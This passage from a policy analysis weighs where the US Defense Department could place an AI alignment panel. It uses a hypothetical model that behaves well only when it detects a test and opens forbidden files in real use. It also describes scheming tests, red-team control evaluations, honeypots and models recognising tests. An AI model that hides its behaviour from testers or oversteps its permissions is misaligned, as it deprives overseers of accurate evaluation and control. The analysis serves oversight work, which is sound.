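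Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO and so has a seat on the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes the department's AI strategy at length but never mentions the committee. The omission is weak evidence that the committee was not shaping the CDAO's plans that spring, since the hearing was about science and technology priorities and Feinberg is responsible for running the committee.

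On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth suggesting six subjects for the committee and asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" then. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the full letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

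All six subjects concern competition with China. Banks wanted the committee to measure China's progress, find out how its officials think about the risks of AGI, and work out how to detect secret AI development there. He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead. He did not ask whether the department's own models do what their operators intend.

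Banks's question about sabotage comes closest. He asked how China might poison or manipulate American AI development and what defenses exist. Tests for a hidden loyalty to Beijing would overlap with tests for a model hiding aims of its own. A panel that started with his question would have at least one senator asking for its results. The risk is that the panel would only ever hear about the Chinese version of the problem.

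Basumallik and colleagues call the letter encouraging and argue that sustained interest from even one or a few members of Congress could keep the committee among the department's priorities. That seems right, but how active the committee is would then depend on which subjects those members care about.

### The test director as a precedent

Congress can arrange for independent judgment to reach the Secretary, as it did in 1983 when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director monitors whether weapons work under realistic conditions before the department spends billions of dollars on them, and so often has to deliver bad news about programs that powerful officials support.

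The director's legal protections are strong. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The President can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, the military departments must report their test results to the director, admit the director's observers to tests and open their records and data. The law also requires that the director have enough staff and money, and lets the director hire federally funded research centers if the Secretary provides the funds.

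The director sends the annual report to the Secretary, the undersecretaries for acquisition and research, the service secretaries and Congress at the same time, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the code. This rule is particularly useful because nobody in the department can hold the report back while they negotiate the wording. A director who sends Congress a classified version must also send an unclassified one.

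Congress has also weakened the post. Until 1993, the director by law reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that provision, according to the site's amendment notes. The director can still take views straight to the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary without anyone's permission. But the change shows that Congress can weaken a statutory reporting line, like the one it gave the head of the Defense Innovation Unit.

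On May 27, 2025, four months after taking office, Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the director's office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That is a cut of 51 percent overall and 63 percent among civilians.

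Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. That October, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, called them "dangerous" and argued that they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, which supports part of Hegseth's argument. It also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) was still pursuing the matter in August, more than a year after the cuts.

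So the law protected the director's position and right to report, but its requirement for adequate staff did not stop the Secretary from removing half the staff. The word "non-statutory" in his memo implies that whatever Congress spelled out was safer than whatever it left to the office's judgment. A few months later, Congress was more specific in the act that created the steering committee. It barred the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams (groups that attack systems to find their weaknesses) that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

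Cuts to an office created by law are also easier for Congress to notice and examine than cuts to a contract panel. Because the director's office exists in law, Senate staff knew whom to ask about, and a provision in a Senate report prompted the GAO review. The cuts to the test office were public within a day, and Congress had an independent account of the damage within about thirteen months, whereas JASON's customers learned late that its contract was ending. The publicity and the independent account did not restore the test office's staff.

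### Scientific staff or a separate body

A panel could join the committee as its scientific staff, or it could be a separate body that reports to Feinberg as Deputy Secretary.

The committee must forecast the path to AGI and assess whether people can override AI, but none of its thirteen members holds a seat because of technical knowledge of alignment. An advisory body working for the committee would provide that knowledge. The department could hire a federally funded research center to manage the scientists, so that they would not need to become officials. Their findings would go to the leaders of every service at once. The body might cost roughly as much as JASON, which costs about $7 million a year.

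The main argument against placing the panel under the steering committee is timing. The committee's report is due in eight weeks, and nobody could recruit, clear and brief a panel by then. The panel would miss the only document the committee owes Congress, and would then have less than a year to work before the committee expired. Prospective members might reasonably refuse to leave other jobs for that. It is also uncertain how active the committee is. If its principals have not been meeting, the panel would be writing for a largely inactive committee.

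The co-chairs would also control the agenda, and some would feel pressure to emphasize China because Congress has asked about it. Two of the six duties concern adversaries and a third is a forecast with no risk assessment, so a panel could work for a year without reviewing an incident log.

A separate body could outlast the committee and bring Feinberg a finding at any time. It would need a charter from him that let it open its own inquiries and required the services and the CDAO to give it records. But it would depend on one person. Feinberg's successor could cancel the charter, and a deputy who lost interest could stop reading its findings. The committee at least gives the vice chiefs a chance to hear a warning and ask about it later.

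Authorizing enough positions would not be sufficient either, because they can go unfilled. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported a GAO finding that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.

The separate body is the better design if Congress writes it into law. The provisions worth copying from the test director are access to records, reports that go to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, and a requirement to explain the head's removal to Congress. A minimum staff size would close the gap that Hegseth's memo exposed. The panel could still brief the steering committee while the committee lasts, without depending on it. If Congress does not act, the choice is closer, because a panel that exists only by Feinberg's memo might not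 outlast the committee.

### The sample warning on this route

Suppose the panel works for Feinberg and, early in 2027, begins to suspect that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test, so it needs more logs. The vice chiefs can order their services to supply incident reports, which is more help than a research office could offer. The regional commands would be harder to get logs from, because they have no named seat on the committee and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no command authority over them. If one refused, the panel would have to decide whether its evidence was good enough to ask Hegseth to intervene.

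The largest advantage of this placement is that the finding reaches Feinberg without first passing through the offices that approved the model. Michael and Stanley would still see it, because any sensible deputy would ask them for a reply, but only after Feinberg had read it.

Feinberg could not judge the technical dispute himself. He would naturally send it to the CDAO, but its head also leads the section 1533 assessment team, so whoever judged the dispute there would work for one of the parties. An outside laboratory could judge it if the panel had money to hire one. Overrides would be hard to assess even then, because a model that recognizes tests might comply when operators switch it off in a drill, and the department would learn little about what it does in real use.

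In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth demanded that the latest models be deployable within 30 days of release. If the panel were the committee's staff and finished its work just after a quarterly meeting, it could wait nearly three months for the next one unless the co-chairs called a special session. A model could be in use across the department well before that meeting.

Feinberg would probably choose something between withdrawing the model and doing nothing. He could leave it available for answering questions but remove its access to files and tools until the panel had more evidence. This would disrupt the department's AI agents most, because they need files and tools to do their work. The CDAO had deployed more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, by May 2026, according to Stanley, and the platform had over 1.2 million users. Users' complaints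 would reach Feinberg before any further evidence from the panel.

He could also do nothing, and current law would not require him to explain why. The committee's one required report will have gone to Congress by January 31, so a warning in March could stay inside the department indefinitely. Under reporting rules like the test director's, Congress would see the finding in the next annual report, about ten months later, or sooner if a congressional committee asked.

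## Under the research and engineering undersecretary

The panel would be one step below the Secretary's own staff and would work for Emil Michael, a former Uber executive whose office runs the department's AI program. Michael told a House subcommittee in May that the office does not exist "to produce white papers or to admire small-scale pilot programs" (*Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, 2026), but a panel of scientists would mostly produce white papers.

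Michael inherited a list of fourteen critical technology areas and cut it to six, including "Applied Artificial Intelligence". A single senior official is responsible for each area and runs "sprints" that must show results within months.

His example of success was the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that used to take six to nine months. He added that people had sent the platform more than 65 million prompts in five months. He did not mention testing or model failures in his account of applied AI.

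### Speed as the measure

In September 2025, a month after taking over the CDAO, Michael wanted AI on every desktop within six to nine months and was spending up to half his time on how to deploy it, according to Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* (2025). GenAI.mil opened about three months later.

In January 2026, Hegseth told the CDAO to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" within 30 days for the strategy's leading projects and to report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Those figures also reflect on Michael's performance. The department has published no comparable figure for how often a model oversteps its operators' limits.

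Michael also chairs the CTO Action Group, which Hegseth created that month to speed up decisions. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Puts Chief Technology Officer In Charge Of DoD Innovation Efforts* quotes Hegseth as writing that the group works through "standardized dashboards, highly prioritized topics, and management by exception". Management by exception means that leaders look closely at a project only when its numbers stray from the plan. A model that is being rolled out on schedule and passing its tests would not draw their attention, so someone would have to bring the panel's finding to the group directly. The Barrier Removal Board, which removes obstacles to AI projects, adds to the pressure for speed.

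Michael would be judging a complaint about his own program, and even a conscientious official in his position would know that a pause would show up in next month's figures. This does not mean that he would bury a warning.

### What he could do with a warning

The case for this placement is that Michael could act on a warning himself. He oversees the CDAO, which runs the models; DARPA, which could pay for research on why one of them misbehaves; and the Test Resource Management Center, which manages the department's test ranges. He could restrict a model, order new tests and fund a repair without asking another undersecretary. Feinberg could order all of that too, but he would need Michael's staff to advise him on which steps to take.

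The department has already shown that it can remove a leading model from its classified systems. Michael helped lead talks with Anthropic over the safeguards the company wanted on military use of its models, and the talks broke down early in 2026. He told reporters that by September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The episode shows that a full replacement takes months, but not how Michael would treat a safety finding, because the dispute was about who sets the limits on military use.

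Replacing a model should be easier now. Around the end of April, the department announced agreements with eight companies to supply AI to its Secret and Top Secret networks, so users who lost one model would probably have another. That helps only if the other models do not have the same fault.

Michael may also see evidence that no other host would. In October President Trump made him one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI with no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It then told AI companies to report incidents and rogue behavior (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and Michael is responsible for how they report. If he shared the reports, the panel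 could check whether a model that opened forbidden files on a military network had done the same for other customers.

His authority is limited, though. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found he has little guarantee that the research the military services pay for themselves follows his priorities. If the Army developed an AI agent with its own money, a warning to Michael might not stop the project. He also does not command the forces in the field.

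The argument that his office has the technical staff is weaker than it seems. In December 2025 Michael said that many of the CDAO's good engineers had left because their work was not reaching users, and that he was on a "recruiting binge" to replace them. He also called the department's early attempts to build its own AI a "dead end" and said it would rely on commercial models, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Consolidates DIU, CDAO Under R&E to Streamline Innovation*. That makes financial sense, since the companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, but it means hiring people who are good at applying other companies' models. Working out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested takes other skills, which the panel would have to bring.

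### The complaint that research would slow AI down

The loudest critics of the CDAO's move worried that it would slow AI adoption. Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the move would signal to the military that AI was still an experiment. They expected the CDAO's tools and policies to get stuck in the ordinary administrative and budget process.

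Their example was a program to connect the military's operations centers, in which the CDAO's developers worked directly with troops and senior leaders. The program produced a basic working version in eighteen months, and it was in use around the world six months later.

On general-purpose AI, events have gone against them, since GenAI.mil opened less than four months after the move. Michael defended the move by saying the old arrangement spread people too thinly, and he pointed out that the Defense Innovation Unit once had as many as 133 projects running.

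Plumb and Horowitz also rejected the idea that speed and responsible use conflict. They wrote that the Pentagon's guardrails, including human oversight, already protected against catastrophic risks. That claim is reasonable for the tools they describe, which read maintenance records or draft contracts, but it is less reassuring for a model that hides its behavior from the people overseeing it.

The point about extra layers still matters for the panel. A new tool gets through them quickly because Michael pushes it, but a warning has to pass through the same layers, possibly with nobody of his rank behind it.

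### What Michael has said about model risk

In June 2026 Michael said he was concerned about AI models that amount to cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He said companies had a duty to be "careful and thoughtful" about what they were building (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

Michael was much less receptive in September, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, warned in a post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views. Michael told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" and attributed the reaction to fear of change. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could limit the harms.

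In October he sounded tougher, but toward the companies. He said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI developers that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Stan (2026) recounts his example in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He said the government found that someone had jailbroken an Anthropic model, meaning they had got around its safeguards, and that the company refused to pull it back. Within two hours, he said, Anthropic was under export controls.

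In the same interview he said, "You can't give models the control over humans." He also promised the administration would act urgently "should there ever be a real issue". The word "ever" suggests he did not think one had arisen yet.

In most of these remarks, the danger comes from people, either attackers who misuse a model or a company that refuses instructions. In the sample warning, no one is doing either, and the company may not know about the problem.

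The panel might do better with Michael if it avoided the language of extinction. In September he said the department must be able to use AI "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He was objecting to limits that a company sets on a commander. But a model that ignores its orders also takes decisions away from the commander, so a finding put in those terms would address a concern he already has.

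### The board he already sponsors

Michael's office already has an advisory body, the STIB. On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved merging two older boards to form it. The Defense Science Board, created in 1956, wrote detailed technical studies. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, drew mostly on business leaders and gave broader advice. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) describes the new board as "built on speed and clarity" and criticizes "indecisive overlapping groups" that delay results.

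One of the two boards, the Defense Innovation Board, had proposed a set of ethics principles for AI, which the department adopted in 2020. The January 2026 strategy does not mention them, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. So outside advisers can change the department's AI policy, but their influence may not last through a change of leadership.

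The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) gives Michael most of the practical control. The board works only on "specific, written tasks" from Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael. It reports to Hegseth or Feinberg through Michael, who "may act" on its advice. His office supports the board at a cost of about $7.1 million a year, roughly what JASON costs. The board ends in February 2028 unless the department renews it.

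The charter allows up to 40 members, and the board has 33. ExecutiveGov lists two former DARPA directors among them, Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman. Another member, Tom Mooney, used to run operations for the Energy Department's cleanup of nuclear sites, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026). The chair is Milan Nikolich of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who held a senior post in the research office from 2018 to 2020.

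The board first met on May 12–14, 2026, in Huntsville, Alabama, to consider whether to give a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Pacific, special status as a major test range. Michael closed the meeting to the public because classified material would come up throughout, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

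Its other known task is to advise on how to organize the Secretary's office to make better use of software. As of early December, the department had not announced any task for it on AI alignment or the reliability of AI models. The research office did not answer questions about the board from Aerospace America, the magazine of an aerospace engineering society.

Congress had required the Kwajalein study by law. It could likewise order a study on alignment, even if Michael never writes a task for one.

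### An alignment panel as a subcommittee

The easiest way to create the panel would be to make it a subcommittee of the board. Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael could do this with a written determination, and the panel would have a staff, a budget and a legal basis from its first day. The board has two permanent subcommittees. One, on strategic options, looks for ideas that would keep the US militarily dominant at lower cost. The other, on national security innovation, covers "emerging and disruptive technologies", a category broad enough to include AI models.

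The panel might also gain some standing. Arnold Punaro, a defense consultant who served on two other Pentagon boards, told Aerospace America that the old Defense Science Board was among the most prestigious advisory committees and had strong support in Congress. But Will Roper, who served on the Defense Innovation Board, said such boards can be "hugely impactful" or "a complete nothing burger", depending on factors that nobody can write into law, such as whether the Pentagon's leaders welcome the advice.

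This arrangement would have a serious drawback. A subcommittee may report only to the full board, and neither it nor any of its members may give updates "directly to the DoW or any Federal officer", even orally. A scientist on the subcommittee who became alarmed could not lawfully brief Feinberg the next day. The rule makes sense for most subjects because it stops a small group from speaking for the whole board, but it is poorly suited to urgent warnings.

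The board also "does not advise on individual DoW procurements". A general study of how models behave under test would be allowed. But a finding that one company's new model is unreliable, delivered just before the department rolls it out, would look much like advice on a purchase. The panel could answer that it was judging how a product behaves in use, whoever sold it. Still, an official who wanted to suppress the finding could argue that the rule barred it, and the lawyers might need weeks to settle the question.

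Michael would also have a large say in who joined. Under the Department of War's *Membership Balance Plan Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), he reviews the candidates with the Secretary's White House liaison before Hegseth or Feinberg makes the appointments, and he nominates new people for the subcommittees. Members serve terms of one to four years, but the department renews them annually, so it could decline to renew a member who had embarrassed the office.

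The rules on members' interests are better suited to the panel. Members serve unpaid and must deliberate without conflicts of interest. That requirement would keep out people with a large stake in the companies whose models they judge, but it might also exclude many of the people who know the models best.

Congress could loosen some of these constraints. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would write the board into law, although Aerospace America reported that the bill had stalled after a failed vote. A short addition to the bill could create an alignment subcommittee, let it choose some of its own questions and allow it to send urgent findings straight to the Secretary.

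### How the sample warning would travel here

If the panel were a subcommittee of the board and Michael had given it a written task to study how new models behave in use, it could get data faster than under most other arrangements. He can tell the CDAO to hand over test records and GenAI.mil logs the same day. Getting incident reports from the services and the commands would depend on their goodwill or on Feinberg ordering their release.

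The delay would come after the panel reached its finding, because the full board has to discuss the finding at a meeting. The board is due to meet about eight times a year, so a finding that just missed one meeting would wait more than six weeks for the next. Federal rules also normally require at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting, and the notice for the May meeting appeared 29 days ahead. Under Hegseth's 30-day deadline, the model could be on every desktop before the board voted.

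Michael would probably learn of the suspicion much earlier, because a federal official must attend every subcommittee meeting from start to finish, and the official assigned to this board works from an office that Michael's organization supports. He could hear within a day, while Feinberg and Hegseth heard nothing.

This placement gives scientists the shortest path to someone who can act on their doubts about a model. If a scientist's suspicion worried the undersecretary, he could have the CDAO cut off the model's access to files and tools that evening, long before any vote.

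If the panel's finding did not worry the undersecretary, the same arrangement would work against the panel. He could ask the CDAO to prepare a rebuttal before the board met. The board's 33 members, most of them specialists in other fields, would then weigh the panel's few logs against a large number of clean test results.

Even if the board backed the panel, its recommendation would go through Michael. The charter gives him no deadline for passing it on, and nobody has to reply. It would probably reach Feinberg with the rebuttal attached, and the scientists could not argue their side in person unless a senior official summoned the board.

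Michael could avoid the meeting schedule by hiring the scientists as a contract panel, which could report each finding to him as soon as it was ready. But he could also let the panel's contract lapse, as the research office did with JASON's in 2019, and few people outside the department might notice.

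## At the Chief Digital and AI Office

The CDAO, now officially the Super Intelligence Office, is one level below Emil Michael and runs many of the systems that an alignment panel would want to study. A memo of December 8, 2021 created it by merging the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the Office of Advancing Analytics. The department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2024) describes the head of the CDAO as the senior official for strengthening and integrating data, AI and digital tools.

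The CDAO also leads the department's work on making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls "responsible AI." GAO's October 14, 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837) describes three parts of the office that share this work. The Responsible AI Division assesses and monitors systems. The Policy Branch compares proposed uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. A panel would most naturally work beside the Responsible AI Division.

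### What the office can see

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million of them were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

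That volume matters because the sample warning depends on a contrast between tests and real use, and a panel elsewhere would have only a handful of logs in which to look for that contrast. Users had sent GenAI.mil more than 65 million prompts by May. If a model overstepped its limits once in every 100,000 prompts, there would be about 650 cases. The real number would be smaller because many prompts never give a model access to files or tools, but it could still be enough to show a pattern.

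The panel could also use the platform to make a comparison that no single vendor could, by giving models from three companies the same task with the same permissions. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31. If all three models opened the forbidden files, the likely cause would be a badly configured account or an unclear instruction. If only one did, the officials who blamed the configuration would have a weaker case.

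The CDAO also deals with vendors. Cameron Stanley, its head, told Congress in May that the office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, a process that once took years. An Air Force official complained to the GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The best time to ask a company for deeper access is before the department signs a contract, and the CDAO is involved at that stage.

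In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth also authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", within security guidelines (Department of War, 2026). An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and Michael must fix the problem or take it to Deputy Secretary Feinberg. Hegseth wrote this order to speed up the use of data, so a reluctant command could argue that he didn't intend it for safety inquiries. Still, no other host could back the panel's data requests with a deadline like this.

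The CDAO's view of the department's AI has gaps. A Marine Corps official told the GAO that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where a mistake could do the most harm. The CDAO also lacks a full list of the department's AI. Its officials counted 378 uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GenAI.mil had trained only about 30,000 people by May, or one user in forty. Users who don't know what a model should be able to open are unlikely to report that it opened something else.

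### The assessment team Congress ordered

Congress made the CDAO the department's main evaluator of AI models in section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary to form a cross-department team led by the head of the CDAO. The team includes representatives of the research undersecretary, the services and the Joint Staff. The combatant commands also have places on it, though they have no named seat on the steering committee.

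Besides the standard framework, the team has to write guidelines for judging models that the department is considering. It must also:

- design the governance of how the department develops, tests and deploys models;
- decide how closely to assess a model according to the risk of its use;
- help different parts of the department work together on testing and deployment;
- set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI.

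Congress listed what the framework must contain, including performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The list does not mention deception, loss of control or a person's ability to override a model. But it includes any other elements that Stanley's team thinks appropriate, so the team could add these three without a new law.

| Deadline | What the law requires |
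|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Form the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the offices that will lead on AI in each area of work |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework and governance structure |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| June 30, 2030 | Choose an office to take over the team's duties |
| December 31, 2030 | End the team |

Hegseth's briefings to Congress, each due within 30 days, cover the first four steps. It is unclear whether the team formed on time. Stanley did not mention the team in his written testimony 18 days before the deadline, and Basumallik and colleagues, writing the month after, did not say whether the department had met it.

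Basumallik and colleagues were more worried about the later dates. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, but the department has until 2028 to finish assessing the systems it already uses. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the team's framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts.

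The schedule is slow enough that a panel starting work next spring could still comment on the framework, help with the assessments and advise the team until 2030, though it would miss the steering committee's report.

### What falls below 500 users

The duty to assess covers only a "major artificial intelligence system", which must meet three conditions. It must connect to, or materially affect, an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must also support military operations, training or planning, or the department's own business. Congress excluded any system that the department uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not yet deployed for operational use.

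These limits have a practical purpose. The team has at least 378 uses of AI to consider and needs some way to set aside the minor ones, and a prototype that changes every week is hard to assess formally. Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress had to draw a line somewhere, but they object that the line may exclude the department's most advanced work, because some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

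User numbers are a particularly poor guide to the risk of loss of control, because the harm an AI agent could do depends on what it can access. An agent with administrator rights on a military network might have five operators, while a tool that summarizes personnel rules might have half a million. The law would require an assessment of the summarization tool, if its failure could do enough harm, but not of the agent.

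The same problem affects new models in their first weeks. Suppose forty planners at one command try a new model that has access to real files. They are too few to meet the threshold, and an official could also exclude the trial as "testing", even though the command is using the model's plans. If the trial goes well and the model moves to GenAI.mil, it will pass 500 users almost at once. By then, the best time to find a fault before it affects many users will have passed.

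Another gap is that Congress required assessments of systems but did not specify whether replacing a system's underlying model calls for a new assessment. The models on the GenAI.mil platform keep changing. The framework could close this gap, since it must include time periods for validating models. Otherwise the department could assess GenAI.mil once, in late 2027, and meet its legal duty with results for models it no longer uses.

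Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask the department how it will assess the systems that fall outside the definition. An alignment panel could take on these systems, which include systems in small trials, classified tools with few users, and research systems with access to real networks. There would be fewer of them than ordinary office tools, so a small group of specialists could look at each one closely.

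### Adding tests for scheming

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research proposed tests for scheming that would suit the section 1533 framework. They suggest using the military's existing testing system, with the controlled tests run during developmental testing and the realistic ones during operational testing.

Pistillo and Stix start from the fact that no existing test can prove a model reliable. Testers can only look for evidence that it is unreliable, so the two compare the process to a background check. Before testing begins, officials would decide how often they could tolerate each kind of failure and record those rates in the master plan that the military already writes for a test program. The plan might say that red teamers with a given level of skill and access should find no more than a certain number of cases of the model secretly reporting to outsiders in several thousand attempts.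 For uses such as warfighting, the acceptable number could be zero.

Setting the rates early makes it harder to explain away a bad result, because nobody can raise the limit after seeing the score. Pistillo and Stix admit that researchers cannot yet say exactly what rate is safe. They would use the numbers to identify clearly unacceptable models and would set stricter limits for more sensitive work.

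They would also test the safeguards around a model. In these "control evaluations", a red team plays the part of a misaligned model and tries to get past the monitoring, the human approvals and the limits on access. This helps with the sample warning, because the result does not depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. If the red team can reach the forbidden files, the safeguards are too weak whether or not the model is misaligned.

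A model that failed operational testing would return to the controlled stage. Testers could save the exact situation in which a monitor flagged something suspicious, then rerun it thousands of times to see what else the model might do. This may be the most useful idea in the proposal for a panel that has only a few odd logs. The panel could estimate how often the behavior occurs, and change the permissions or the wording of the instructions between runs to see which of them mattered.

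While the department waits for new guidance, Pistillo and Stix would put the scheming tests into the success metrics of its prototype agreements with AI companies. A company has to meet those metrics before its prototype agreement can lead to a follow-on production contract. Many of the custom models for classified work will never be released to the public, so outside researchers will have no chance to find what the department's testers miss.

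Apollo Research connected the proposal to section 1533 in December 2025, as Congress was finishing the law. The company evaluates models for scheming, so it has an interest in seeing such tests adopted. But its idea fits the law's wording, which calls for "procedures" for testing and "methodologies" for assessing models.

The main weakness, which Pistillo and Stix acknowledge, is that operational testing would rely partly on "honeypots", realistic traps that tempt a misaligned model to misbehave. These are difficult to build because models are getting better at recognizing tests. Replaying saved incidents has the same problem if something in the replay reveals that it is a test. The tests also need people to design and run them, and the CDAO has had trouble staffing much simpler work.

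### The office's record on responsible AI

The CDAO's ten responsible-AI positions date from a 2023 memo and include one for an AI ethicist. The office had filled three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told the GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it reorganized after its move under Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

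The staff also had much unfinished work. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 efforts, and Oliverio reported that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. Some of those belong to other parts of the department, so the CDAO is not solely responsible for the delay.

The Responsible AI Working Council is the closest comparison to an advisory panel. Since 2021, officials from different parts of the department have brought it problems with responsible AI. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and work on government-wide risk management, had kept the division from organizing meetings.

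Officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while building its own oversight system. A fault like the one in the sample warning is easiest to see when several offices compare notes, and the department's main forum for doing so did not meet for most of a year.

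The council is meeting again, but it has no charter to say who does what or how often it must meet, so the GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again". Lack of time is a more ordinary explanation for the lapse than hostility to safety. It is also more worrying for the panel, because a later head of the CDAO may well support the panel and still have no one free to arrange its next meeting.

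The GAO also asked officials in ten parts of the department about one AI project each, ranging from target recognition to AI agents. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the less favorable answers. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible AI tenets, six general guidelines from a 2021 memo by the Deputy Secretary. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the GAO warned that findings from ten cases do not generalize to the whole department.

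The results were better on formal oversight. Nine of the ten had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so officials can treat them as advice.

The GAO recommended that Hegseth have the CDAO give the council a charter and that he deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by October 22, eight days after the report came out, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would.

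Eight days is too short a time to judge anyone, but the department has had longer to act on an earlier GAO recommendation that the CDAO assign someone to finish defining the department's AI workforce. In August 2024 the department sent GAO a plan in which it agreed and said it would issue new guidance. The recommendation was still open in May 2026.

Unclear responsibilities are an older problem. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) found that the CDAO was late in producing a required plan and policy, and that its role was so poorly defined that people confused it with the Chief Information Office's. Congress has since put the head of the CDAO in charge of model assessment, and Hegseth has given the office specific powers over data and told it to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy. These changes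 make it clearer who leads on adopting and assessing AI, but the council still has no written account of its own role.

### The conflict of interest

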